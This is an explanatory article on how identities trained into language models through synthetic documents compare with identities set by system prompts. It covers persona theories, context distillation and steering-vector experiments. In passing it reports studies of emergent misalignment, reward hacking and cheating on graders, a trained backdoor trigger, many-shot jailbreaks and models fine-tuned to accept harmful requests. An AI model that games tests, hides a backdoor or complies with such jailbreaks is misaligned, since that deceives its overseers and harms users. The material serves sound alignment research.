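# Identities Trained into Language Models from Documents Compared with Identities Set by Prompts

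## Two ways to give a language model an identity

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (roughly a word or part of one) given the text before it. Chat products built on such models usually speak as a particular character, with a name, a maker, a manner and some declared values. Developers usually supply that character either by describing it in a prompt that the model processes at the start of every conversation, or by training the model on text about the character until its behaviour changes without a prompt. Both methods can produce the same answer to "who are you?", but only experiments can show whether the two models also behave alike on other questions, under pressure, or after more training.

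A developer first pretrains a language model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a huge corpus of web pages, books and code. The pretrained model can continue almost any document in the voice of almost any author.

Post-training narrows a pretrained model's many voices to that of an assistant, which answers questions, declines some requests and goes by a given name. It combines supervised training on example conversations with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards some answers over others. Every commercial chatbot therefore already has a sort of trained-in identity before an experimenter adds another.

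A system prompt is text that an operator places before the conversation to tell the model who it is or how to behave, without changing the model's weights.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its weights. Many researchers use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

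Most fine-tuning for character uses conversations in which the assistant behaves as the developer wants. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) instead uses articles, posts and papers that treat some claim as true, and these need not show the assistant doing anything. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) described the pipeline at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) refined it in *Believe It or Not* to study how deeply models believe the claims they learn this way.

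Both groups taught facts about the world, such as a wrong oven temperature for cakes, but the same steps work for claims about the model itself. A convenient example comes from Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, who trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The original model rarely picks the American cheeses, so the effect of training is easy to see. Teaching that preference by documents would go roughly like this:

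1. The experimenter writes a "universe context", an account several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim holds. Here it would describe the model, explain where the preference came from and mention occasions on which it showed. A language model then draws a set of key facts from the account.
2. For each key fact, the language model lists kinds of document in which the fact might naturally turn up, such as news articles, textbooks or academic papers.
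3. It expands each kind into specific ideas, say a food magazine's comparison of the picnic advice that different chatbots give.
4. It writes the documents out in full, several for each idea.
5. It criticises each draft and rewrites it to be more realistic and consistent.
6. The experimenter puts a short fixed tag before every document and masks it, which means that the training loss ignores the tag's own tokens.
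7. The experimenter mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
8. The model trains on the mixture with the pretraining objective, predicting each next token.

The account in the first step has to be long because a bare claim leaves too much open. Slocum and colleagues ask whether the Earth's year would change length if gravity followed an inverse cube law, or whether some mechanism would preserve it. Similarly, stating only that a model prefers American cheese leaves open whether it would recommend Brie to someone cooking a French dinner.

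A typical run in their study used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 web pages. The synthetic documents totaled about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For implausible claims, the number of distinct documents matters as well as the amount of training. When the group held the training steps fixed and cut the corpus to 2,000 distinct documents, agreement with plausible claims fell only slightly, but agreement with one implausible claim on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50%.

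Wang and colleagues originally reported that the revision step substantially strengthened the effect. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, so revision had partly been repairing bad drafts. With the bug fixed, the benefit was smaller. Slocum and colleagues still found that one round of revision helped, while a second added nothing or did slight harm.

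The tag and the web pages are used because a model trained on the synthetic documents alone tends to bring up their subject unprompted. After training on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model mentioned the drug in an answer about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding web text makes this less common. The masked tag reduces it further, because the model learns the content but associates bringing it up with a cue that users never type. Even with both, the model still brings up the subject too often. Work on character also uses the mixing step, as in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), which combines synthetic documents about a behavioural profile with general web text.

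Researchers also train on the documents at different stages. Slocum and colleagues trained a finished assistant. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, applied SDF right after pretraining, then trained the model on conversations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, likewise used documents about the developer's written specification of the model's behaviour, training on them between pretraining and alignment training. Later training can alter an identity introduced at these earlier stages, whereas no further training follows when the documents are added to a finished assistant.

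### The contrast in symbols

Write θ for the model's weights, x for the user's message, y for the reply and s for the system prompt. A prompted identity draws its replies from

p_θ(y | s, x)

and a trained one from

p_θ′(y | x),

where θ′ stands for the weights after training on a set of documents D. In the first expression the identity is part of the input. Delete s and the distribution returns exactly to p_θ(y | x). In the second, the input contains no line about the identity that a user could delete or the model could quote. The two also combine, since an operator can put a system prompt in front of a trained model and sample from p_θ′(y | s, x).

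SDF arrives at θ′ by starting from θ and lowering

−Σ_d Σ_t log p(d_t | d_<t),

the total surprise at each token d_t of each document d in D, given the tokens before it. Neither x nor y occurs in this expression. The training rewards the model for predicting what an article says about it, and nothing in the loss specifies how it should reply to a user. If its choice of cheese changes, that is generalisation from the documents, or out-of-context learning. A system prompt relies on in-context learning instead, because the relevant sentence is there in the input when the model replies.

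Fine-tuning a model on a system prompt has a different effect from putting that prompt in its context. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) explains the difference. A prompted model predicts what follows the text, while fine-tuning on the text makes the text itself more probable. For example, a model prompted with the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list assigns high probability to counting in order, but it does not learn to start with 64. By the same logic, training on the sentence "you prefer American cheese" would mainly make the model more likely to write that sentence.

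### Context distillation

The same paper introduced a way of moving a prompt's effect into the weights. In context distillation, the prompted model acts as teacher and an unprompted copy learns to match its output. Averaged over inputs, as in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), and with the symbols above, the loss is

L(θ′) = E_x [ KL( p_θ(y | s, x) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) ) ].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the second distribution departs from the first. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of a reply's first probability to its second, taken over replies drawn from the first distribution, and it equals zero only when the distributions are the same. Minimising L therefore moves the trained identity's distribution over replies towards that of the prompted one.

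Askell and colleagues distilled a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. They ran the prompted model over a mixture of pretraining text and Stack Exchange questions, stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely next tokens at each position, and trained the unprompted models to reproduce them. On many of their evaluations, the distilled models performed about as well as the prompted ones. Human raters slightly favored the prompted version of the largest model, preferring the distilled version in 46% of comparisons. The group suggested that repeated distillation might be like loading the model with "a long-term memory or pseudo-identity".

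Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, trained a simple personality into a model, using a prompt that told it to always be sad. Negative sentiment in the model's unprompted replies rose smoothly over training until it matched the prompted model's. Stopping early left the model only somewhat sad, so training can produce degrees of an identity that are hard to set by rewording a prompt.

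*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that reverses the divergence. It samples replies from the unprompted student and penalises those to which the prompted teacher assigns low probability. The original loss instead penalises the student for giving too little probability to the teacher's replies, which can make a small model spread its probability over too many replies. On medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.4% without a system prompt and 72.2% with a medical one. Ordinary distillation raised the unprompted model's score to 75.2%, and the reversed form raised it to 76.7%. An exact copy of the teacher would only have matched its 72.2%, so distillation did more than copy. Practice on questions from the same dataset may explain part of the gain.

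Developers use a looser form of the technique when they train character. Khursheed and colleagues put a constitution (a written statement of the character's rules) in gpt-oss-20b's prompt and had the model answer questions. They kept the answers and reasoning that were consistent with the constitution, then trained the model on them with the constitution removed. This trains a model to copy its own prompted behaviour, whereas SDF alone trains it on descriptions of a character, without examples of how that character talks.

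### Where the information sits and what form it takes

"Prompting versus fine-tuning" often combines two differences. The first is whether the information is in the context or in the weights. The second is whether the text describes a trait or demonstrates it. The cheese preference can be given to a model in any of the four combinations.

| | In the context | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Description | System prompt: a sentence stating that the assistant prefers American cheeses | SDF: articles and papers reporting that the model prefers American cheeses |
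| Demonstration | Few-shot examples: sample exchanges, placed before the user's question, in which the assistant picks an American cheese | Chat-transcript training: fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant picks an American cheese |

Comparing a system prompt with a model trained on chat transcripts changes both the form of the identity information, from description to demonstrations, and its place, from the prompt to the weights. If the trained model holds its character better, either change may be the reason. Comparing a system prompt with SDF keeps the form fixed and varies the place, which makes SDF very useful for studying how trained and prompted identities differ. The two still differ in length, since a system prompt runs to a few sentences or pages and an SDF corpus to millions of tokens.

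Context distillation from a system prompt combines opposite corners of the table. The model first acts on a description in its context, and training then stores the resulting demonstrations in its weights.

Only the lower right cell trains the model on the behaviour itself, but there is evidence that it isn't the only one that can reliably change behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored, without demonstrating it. Training on these documents could raise or lower the actual rate of such exploits.

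Document format is also easy to confuse with description, but documents can demonstrate behavior too. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, trained on 14 million tokens of short stories in which an AI acts well. A conversation can also describe behavior without demonstrating it, as when a user asks the assistant about its values and it lists them. The same group rewrote documents about Claude's constitution as conversations of this kind and trained separate models on each version. Models trained on the documents did better on tests of recall and of whether the model made up answers, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. The group suggests that pretraining has accustomed the model to absorbing facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant invents things. Slocum and colleagues found that format mattered less when teaching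 false facts. Conversations worked as well as documents, provided that the loss covered both the user's words and the assistant's.

Some methods combine training with prompting. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a model to treat a fact supplied in the prompt as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned it on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact placed before it in a marked slot of the prompt, and then put new facts in the slot. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new fact as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt, 9% of the time. After training on ten thousand other facts, it did so 86% of the time.

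### Six tests for a disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, even when the prompt doesn't mention that behavior. Six tests can measure it. The second, third and sixth come from the belief-depth study by Slocum and colleagues.

1. The trait appears unprompted. A user asks for a picnic menu, says nothing about preferences, and gets American cheese. To be fair to a prompted identity, the system prompt should stay in place and only the user's message should be silent about the trait, since otherwise the identity fails by definition. A model that brings cheese into a tax question does not pass with distinction. It has the side effect that the masked tag is there to prevent.
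2. It reaches indirect tasks, where the trait matters but is not the topic. The model might write code for a grocery site and have to choose the default cheeses, or estimate a restaurant's import costs.
3. It resists challenge. The user might doubt the answer, a second model might argue against it for several turns, or an instruction might warn that recent training planted something false.
4. The model attributes the trait to itself. Documents about a named model teach a fact about whatever bears that name. Treating the fact as "about me", in choices as well as in words, is a further step.
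5. It survives further training, which may be unrelated to the trait or may reward its opposite. The test fits prompted identities badly, because there is nothing in the weights to survive. One can only ask whether the retrained model still follows the same prompt.
6. It resembles ordinary knowledge internally. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to separate true statements from false ones, and then check on which side the new claim falls. Sutradhar and Roger instead decode the activations into words and count how often terms like "false" and "wrong" surface.

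These tests can disagree. A model that Wang and colleagues trained on documents about inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when shown the true and false versions side by side. Calling that trait simply present or absent would be misleading. The tests also suit facts better than character. "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" is a claim about the world that the model can check against the other physics it knows, whereas "I prefer American cheese" may become true because the model learned to say it and act on it.

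Passing all six tests would not show whether the model has a self, either. Wang and colleagues define belief loosely, as behaving consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts. They are uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense, and they also leave open whether models have preferences. The six tests measure behaviour and activations, and a model that had thoroughly learned to play a cheese-loving character could in principle pass them all. Whether playing the character would then differ from being it is a philosophical question that higher test scores would not resolve.

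## How documents and prompts act on the model

A system prompt can address the model as "you", while the articles in an SDF corpus describe a named model in the third person. Theories of what language models learn differ on how much this should matter. Researchers have also measured what training and prompting change inside models, but mostly in models trained on demonstrations, so applying those results to training on documents involves some guesswork.

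### Self-locating knowledge

Self-locating knowledge is knowledge of who or what one is among the things one knows about. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) explains it with an example borrowed from the philosophers Egan and Titelbaum. In the example, Brad Pitt wakes up with extreme amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows some facts about Brad Pitt, but he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he won't look for it until it occurs to him that he might be the man in the story.

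A language model is situationally aware if it knows how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and connects this knowledge to itself. The last condition is needed because a model that doesn't make this connection could recall every published detail of a safety test and still not use any of it while taking the test.

A model trained on articles about gpt-oss-20b's taste in cheese is like the amnesiac. It might correctly report that gpt-oss-20b prefers American cheeses and then recommend Brie. To act on the articles, it also needs the information that it is gpt-oss-20b, which the articles may not supply. Post-training can supply it, because developers reward the assistant for accurate statements about itself. A one-line system prompt giving the model's name can also supply it. Berglund and colleagues also thought that a large enough model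 might infer which model it is from pretraining alone, since that fact would make its picture of the world more accurate.

When a system prompt says "you prefer American cheeses", the model doesn't have to work out that the sentence is about itself or recall it from training. Berglund and colleagues illustrate recall with a chatbot that answers in German. It might do so because the prompt tells it to, or because the question exactly matches an example it memorised in training. They are interested in the case where the relevant document shares no keywords with the prompt, and the model has to connect the two without writing out any reasoning. If recognising itself and recalling the document were all that mattered, prompts should work at least as well as documents, and often better.

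### Choosing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a pretrained model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting the next line of a speech or a forum argument requires some model of the person speaking. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They do not claim the idea is original, and they are unsure how complete an explanation it is.

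The formal statement in *The persona selection model* treats post-training as a change in probabilities. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over the characters that the Assistant might turn out to be. Each training example then adds weight to the characters who would have given that reply and takes weight from those who wouldn't. With c for a character and (x_i, y_i) for the training examples, this amounts to

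p(c | training) ∝ p(c) ∏_i p(y_i | x_i, c).

What comes out is still a distribution, so a system prompt s can narrow it further:

p(c | training, s) ∝ p(c | training) p(s | c).

The account explains some otherwise strange results. Researchers who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code found that it also generated statements about wanting to harm people. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces broadly harmful behaviour. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a colleague's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training examples are evidence that the Assistant is malicious. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds may give the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century.

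Marks and colleagues extend the same reasoning to documents. A declarative statement about the Assistant is more evidence about who the Assistant is, and it can affect behaviour just as an example conversation can.

This gives a good theoretical reason to expect prompts to do as well as documents. Suppose that, after post-training, the odds that the Assistant is a lover of American cheese are 1 to 99. If a corpus of documents favours that character over the alternatives by a factor of 1,000, the odds become roughly 10 to 1. A system prompt that favours it by the same factor produces the same odds, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the evidence is in the weights or the context. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. These prompts contain many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and enough examples can outweigh what the model learned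 in post-training.

It may be hard, though, for a prompt to provide evidence as strong as documents do. If developers train a model on the same insecure code but add a request for insecure code to each prompt, the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully, as praise for real bullying would. An instruction in a system prompt might weaken the evidence in the same way. Operators routinely give assistants roles, and an assistant could follow the instruction whatever its taste in cheese, so the instruction reveals little about what the assistant is like. Role-play is a less likely explanation for forty thousand articles that treat the preference as an established fact. This is an inference from the account, and experiments would be needed to measure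 the size of the effect.

On a stricter version of the account, fine-tuning only conditions the model's predictions on new evidence. Marks and colleagues consider this somewhat too strong, and one of their observations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits it badly. They gave the model a user's message announcing a coin flip, with heads for a probability puzzle and tails for a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the underlying pretrained model usually gave each side a probability of around 50%. Pure text prediction gives no reason to favor the outcome the Assistant would prefer, so post-training had evidently changed how the model predicts the user's text as well as the Assistant's.

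### Predictor or character

If a model simulates an Assistant, there might be something else behind the simulation. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth", an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no goals, so any goals in the output belong to the simulated Assistant. The views in between include a simple mechanism that selects characters to serve some end.

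*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a research note on an open model from Alibaba, reduces the question to two readings that lead to different predictions. On the "predictor" reading, the model works out what the Qwen3 character would do and then does it, including any mistakes the character would make. On the "just-persona" reading, the model is the character and uses everything it knows to pursue what the character cares about.

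The note's example is a set of documents claiming that Qwen3 believes chlorine gas to be safe for humans, although the gas is in fact harmful. A predictor should call the gas safe when its system prompt names it as Qwen3 and harmful when the prompt names it as Claude. A model that just is the character should call the gas harmful under either name, because it has learned the truth and doesn't want to hurt anyone. (Qwen3-32B mostly fitted the second description, with some signs of the first when the error was harmless.)

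On the predictor reading, documents should be a powerful way to change behaviour, but the change should last only while the model uses the name given in the documents. A system prompt could then switch off a document-trained identity by giving the model another name. On the character reading, an article about the model is a report that may be mistaken. Someone who reads in a newspaper that he hates his neighbours doesn't usually start hating them, and a model with settled values might similarly learn what people write about it without conforming. The model should then adopt descriptions that fit its existing values more easily than descriptions that conflict with them.

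A system prompt identifies the character to predict if the model is a predictor, but it is a request from an operator if the model is a character. Even a bare "You are Qwen3" might work as an implicit instruction to act the way people describe Qwen3, so a model that is simply obeying could look like a predictor. The note therefore proposes using context distillation to train the name into the weights and then testing without a system prompt.

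### The persona hierarchy model

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain when a trait learned in one context will show up in others. It proposes that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when there is no system prompt, and many local personas that particular system prompts bring out. On this account, the default persona influences behaviour under all the local ones. Training in a context close to the default changes the default persona, so the new behaviour spreads, whereas the effects of training in a context that brings out a very different character stay mostly with that character.

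Their opening demonstration compares training and prompting directly. Without a system prompt, Qwen3-4B accepted none of the harmful requests in their test. A system prompt that told it to accept them raised acceptance to 76.1%. Fine-tuning it to accept them, with no system prompt, raised acceptance to 100%, and a system prompt that then told the fine-tuned model to refuse lowered acceptance only to 26.2%. The prompts changed behaviour a great deal in both directions but did not fully override training. This is a hard test of prompting because each prompt had to oppose a trained habit, whereas a prompt that set a preference about cheese would meet less resistance.

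For the main experiment they trained 120 models, covering four behaviours, fifteen system prompts and two base models. The behaviours were using the word "goblin", reasoning concisely, flattering users about their solutions, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. They then tested each model under the other prompts too and calculated the narrowness of what it had learned:

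Δ(s) = B(s) − the average of B(s′).

B(s) is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt s, and s′ runs over the other prompts, except any that ask for the behaviour. For example, Llama-3.1-8B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It did so in 60.1% of replies under that prompt and 50.5% under the others, a narrowness of 9.6 percentage points, so the habit mostly carried over to other prompts.

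To see whether they could predict how narrow the learning would be before training, the group ran each system prompt over 10,000 web passages and averaged the model's internal state at the last token of the input. They then measured the angle between this average and the default prompt's. Prompts with larger angles tended to produce narrower learning, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. These correlations leave much of the variation unexplained, and the group recommends using the angle only to rank prompts by how far a behaviour is likely to spread.

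They next changed the distance. They trained the model, under a "playful mentor" prompt, to reproduce the replies it gave to 8,000 web passages under the default prompt. When they then taught it reward hacking under the playful mentor prompt, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, so reward hacking was about as common under other prompts as under that one. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour they tried. Training the playful mentor to match other characters instead of the default also made reward hacking spread more, but the effect was smaller. That training had also moved the playful mentor part of the way towards the default, which fits the theory, though extra training of any kind may explain some of the effect.

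Earlier training also had lasting effects. After the group taught a model to mention goblins under the default prompt, the flattery it later learned under other prompts spread more widely, and narrowness fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

To find where in the input the learned behaviour depended on changed activations, the group also replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at chosen tokens with those of the original model and checked whether the behaviour disappeared. Replacing activations at the system prompt did the most to remove narrow habits. For habits that had spread, replacing them at the few tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same whatever the system prompt, had more effect. Broadly learned traits thus seem to be tied to the start of the assistant's turn.

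If changes to the default persona make a trait spread, protecting that persona should limit the spread. Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty for changes in the model's replies under the default prompt, measured by KL divergence. Llama's goblin rate under prompts other than the training prompt dropped from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. They also tried the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems with a grader that a model could cheat. Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B cheated in 42–55% of its answers, including 53.6% under a system prompt that forbade cheating. Adding the penalty reduced the rate to at most 0.2% under every prompt, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

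All of these models learned from demonstrations, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to contexts "carried by a document". An article doesn't look much like an assistant's turn, so what a model learns through SDF might stay tied to articles. The masked tag in front of each SDF document relies on something similar to help keep the subject out of unrelated chats. But an article about the model's own character might change the default persona directly, because it describes that persona. A reasonable first step would be to measure the distance between a tagged document and the default prompt using Zhao and colleagues' method.

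### One vector added to every input

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines what fine-tuning adds inside Google's Gemma 3 12B. At each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations and revises them layer by layer. Researchers can steer a model by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations as it runs.

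The tasks tested whether a model could draw conclusions from its training data that no single example contained. In one, the model learned to choose the risky option in various situations and was then tested on whether it would describe itself as risky. In another, it learned the outputs of a function with a meaningless codename and then had to describe the function. In a third, it learned the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and then had to name the city.

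The group trained a LoRA adapter on a single layer. They then recorded what it added to that layer's output at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 additions almost all lay along a single line. The adapter had learned something close to one vector, although it could in principle have learned a different response to each input.

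When they added the extracted vector to the original model, it reproduced part of the adapter's effect on the function task. Vectors they trained from scratch worked as well as the adapters or better on the tasks other than the backdoor described below. For a model trained to play safe, the words most closely aligned with the extracted vector included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions", but also "clarinet". They hypothesize that the original model already has a representation of caution, which it also uses elsewhere, including when it describes itself, and that training strengthens this representation.

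A simplified example shows how training differs from prompting. A user's message x produces activations h(x) at one point in the model. A system prompt s changes them to h(x) + g(s, x), where g(s, x) is the prompt's effect on later tokens. Training changes them to h(x) + v, where v is the same for every message. In this example, the model's choice of cheese depends on a single score computed from these activations. Positive scores favour American cheese, and the logistic function converts the score into the probability of choosing it. The prompt and the trained vector each add 3 to the score.

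| User's message | Original model | With system prompt | System prompt deleted | Trained vector, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a picnic | −2 (12%) | +1 (73%) | −2 (12%) | +1 (73%) |
| Plan a French dinner | −4 (2%) | −1 (27%) | −4 (2%) | −1 (27%) |

The two methods give identical results while the prompt is in place. Deleting the prompt removes its contribution, g, but not the contribution from training, v. On a tax question, v may have no effect, or it may make the model more likely to mention cheese.

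A model can behave differently in different contexts even when the same vector is always added, because later layers can respond to the vector differently depending on the context. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a vector for a backdoor task, in which the model should take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Although they added the vector whether or not the trigger appeared, the model behaved correctly on almost all new examples of the kind used in training. But neither this model nor the one with an adapter learned to report that it had a backdoor.

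The explanation has limits that matter for trained identities. For functions and cities, the group added the directly trained vectors only at the tokens of the codename. An identity stored that way would affect the model's behavior when the model's name appeared in the conversation but might do little otherwise, which brings back the amnesiac's problem. Adapters on all layers also did very poorly on the function and city tests, so the result applies to single-layer training. None of the tasks used descriptive documents. One vector could plausibly encode a liking for American cheese, but it is harder to see how it could encode the history and many specific events that a universe context supplies.

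### Persona directions

Vectors also let researchers compare prompting and training inside the same model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. According to Marks and colleagues' summary of the experiments behind that work, Chen and colleagues found directions in the model's activations for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Pushing the activations along a direction brings out the trait. Training data, system prompts and examples in the context can all move the model along the same directions. This is probably the best evidence from inside a model that prompting and training can make the same kind of change, and Marks and colleagues cite it to support treating fine-tuning as conditioning.

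The directions seem to come from pretraining. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is.

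Even if a prompt and a training run shift a model in the same direction, they may not change it equally deeply. Both might make a model sound like Aristotle without changing which statements it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that truth representations moved little under prompting or simple persona fine-tuning and more under some other kinds of training.

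Trained identities can also shift during a conversation. Lu and colleagues identified an "Assistant Axis" in activation space, with the trained Assistant near one end and helpful human professionals close by. The same axis exists in the pretrained models. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant's end, after which it behaved less like an assistant. According to a newsletter article, *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones*, capping activations to hold the assistant persona in place cut harmful responses from 83% to 41% in Qwen3 32B and from 65% to 33% in Llama 3.3 70B. The Assistant is about as thoroughly trained as any identity, so training an identity into the weights evidently doesn't protect it from everything in the context.

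### Which layers the training changes

How far a trait spreads also depends on where in the model the training happens. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models on unsafe advice in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. Write p_in for the rate in the training subject and p_out for the rate in another subject. Across five models and many training settings, the two rates roughly followed

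Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how quickly the trait spreads to the new subject as the model learns it in the old one.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of regularisation mostly moved models along the same line. These settings reduced spread mainly by making the model learn less. Changing which layers were trained altered the line itself. For spread from medicine to home repairs, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. If two models both give unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions and 16% of repair questions, and further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the repair rate would rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and about 26% with the shallower one. Training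 late layers gave the shallower slope in all ten pairs of subjects the group tested for unsafe advice.

Depth made almost no difference for sycophancy, which spread to new subjects about as fast as the models learned it in the original one. Even a trait with a simple name can therefore spread in its own way, and a result about unsafe advice may not apply to a preference about cheese.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried steering, and the results fit poorly with the idea that fine-tuning just adds a vector. Steering produced the most unsafe advice when applied to the middle layers, and the spread of that advice to other subjects showed no consistent trend with depth. If training a layer were equivalent to steering at that layer, the two should have shown the same pattern. A constant vector may describe some trained traits well but miss whatever makes unsafe advice spread further when early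 layers are trained.

These experiments also trained on demonstrations, but they suggest a useful check for work on documents. Researchers could train only the early layers or only the late layers on the same corpus, then compare how broadly the described trait generalizes. They can't choose layers this way when they set an identity with a system prompt.

### What the accounts predict

Several of the theories allow for a system prompt to work as well as documents while it stays in place, so together they don't predict a general advantage for documents. Prompts should be least effective where something counteracts the described trait, such as the trained refusals in Qwen3-4B or a user's arguments. Anthropic has found that facts taught by documents withstand argument better than facts stated in a prompt.

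| Account | Documents | System prompts | When prompts should do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-locating knowledge | Change behaviour only if the model connects the named subject to itself | Make the connection by addressing the model as "you" | In general, and they may do better |
| Persona selection | Shift the odds between possible characters in every conversation | Shift the same odds while present | When the prompt is equally strong evidence about the character |
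| Predictor reading | Produce the described trait, errors included, under the described name | Set which character the model predicts | When the prompt describes the character as fully and as credibly |
| Character reading | Teach the model what others write about it, with less effect where its values disagree | Act as an operator's request, within the same values | When the trait suits the character's existing values |
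| Persona hierarchy | Spread widely if they change the default persona, and stay narrow otherwise | Redirect the default persona without fully overriding it | When the trait doesn't conflict with the default persona |
| Constant vector | Add the same push to every input, if one vector can carry the trait | Add a push only while present | When the prompt stays in place and pushes equally hard |
| Persona directions | Move the model along existing trait directions | Move it along the same directions | When the shifts are equally large |
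| Trained layers | Spread some traits further when training changes early layers | No prediction, since no weights change | No prediction |

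## Experiments that train on descriptions without demonstrations

To test whether descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour, researchers have to keep examples of that behaviour out of the training set. The first such experiments, in 2023, used toy chatbots, and later ones have studied cheating on tasks, trusting strangers and sharing a fishery.

### From a sentence about Pangolin to an answer in German

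Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and wrote a one-sentence description of each. The Pangolin chatbot, for example, answers in German. They took pretrained models that had no post-training and fine-tuned them on these descriptions, then gave the models questions along with a chatbot's name. A reply scored a point if it did what that chatbot's description said.

The test prompt for Pangolin stated in English that Pangolin had received the input "What's the weather like?", and the model had to write the reply. To produce "Es ist sonnig", the model had to connect the name with the description, use the description to predict Pangolin's next words, and write them in German. GPT-3 had already learned German in pretraining, so the description only had to bring out an existing ability.

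In the first attempt, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots after up to five passes over 300 identical copies of each description. It had scored 2% before training, and the group attributed the difference to noise in the grading. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that no version demonstrated the task. Accuracy rose to 17% with these paraphrases, and to 37% when the group also added demonstrations of three other chatbots, which could teach the model that descriptions predict behaviour. The demonstrations had no effect without the paraphrases.

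The 37% average covers very different results for the seven chatbots:

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | Largest GPT-3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the antonym of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's international calling code | 60% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a message | 10% |
| Narwhal | Labels the sentiment of a text | 10% |
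| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% |

Pangolin and Albatross may have done worst because their questions already have an obvious reply. For "How do I file my taxes?", that is an ordinary answer in English, whereas a bare adjective has no particularly obvious reply. This explanation fits the low scores for names and sentiment less well.

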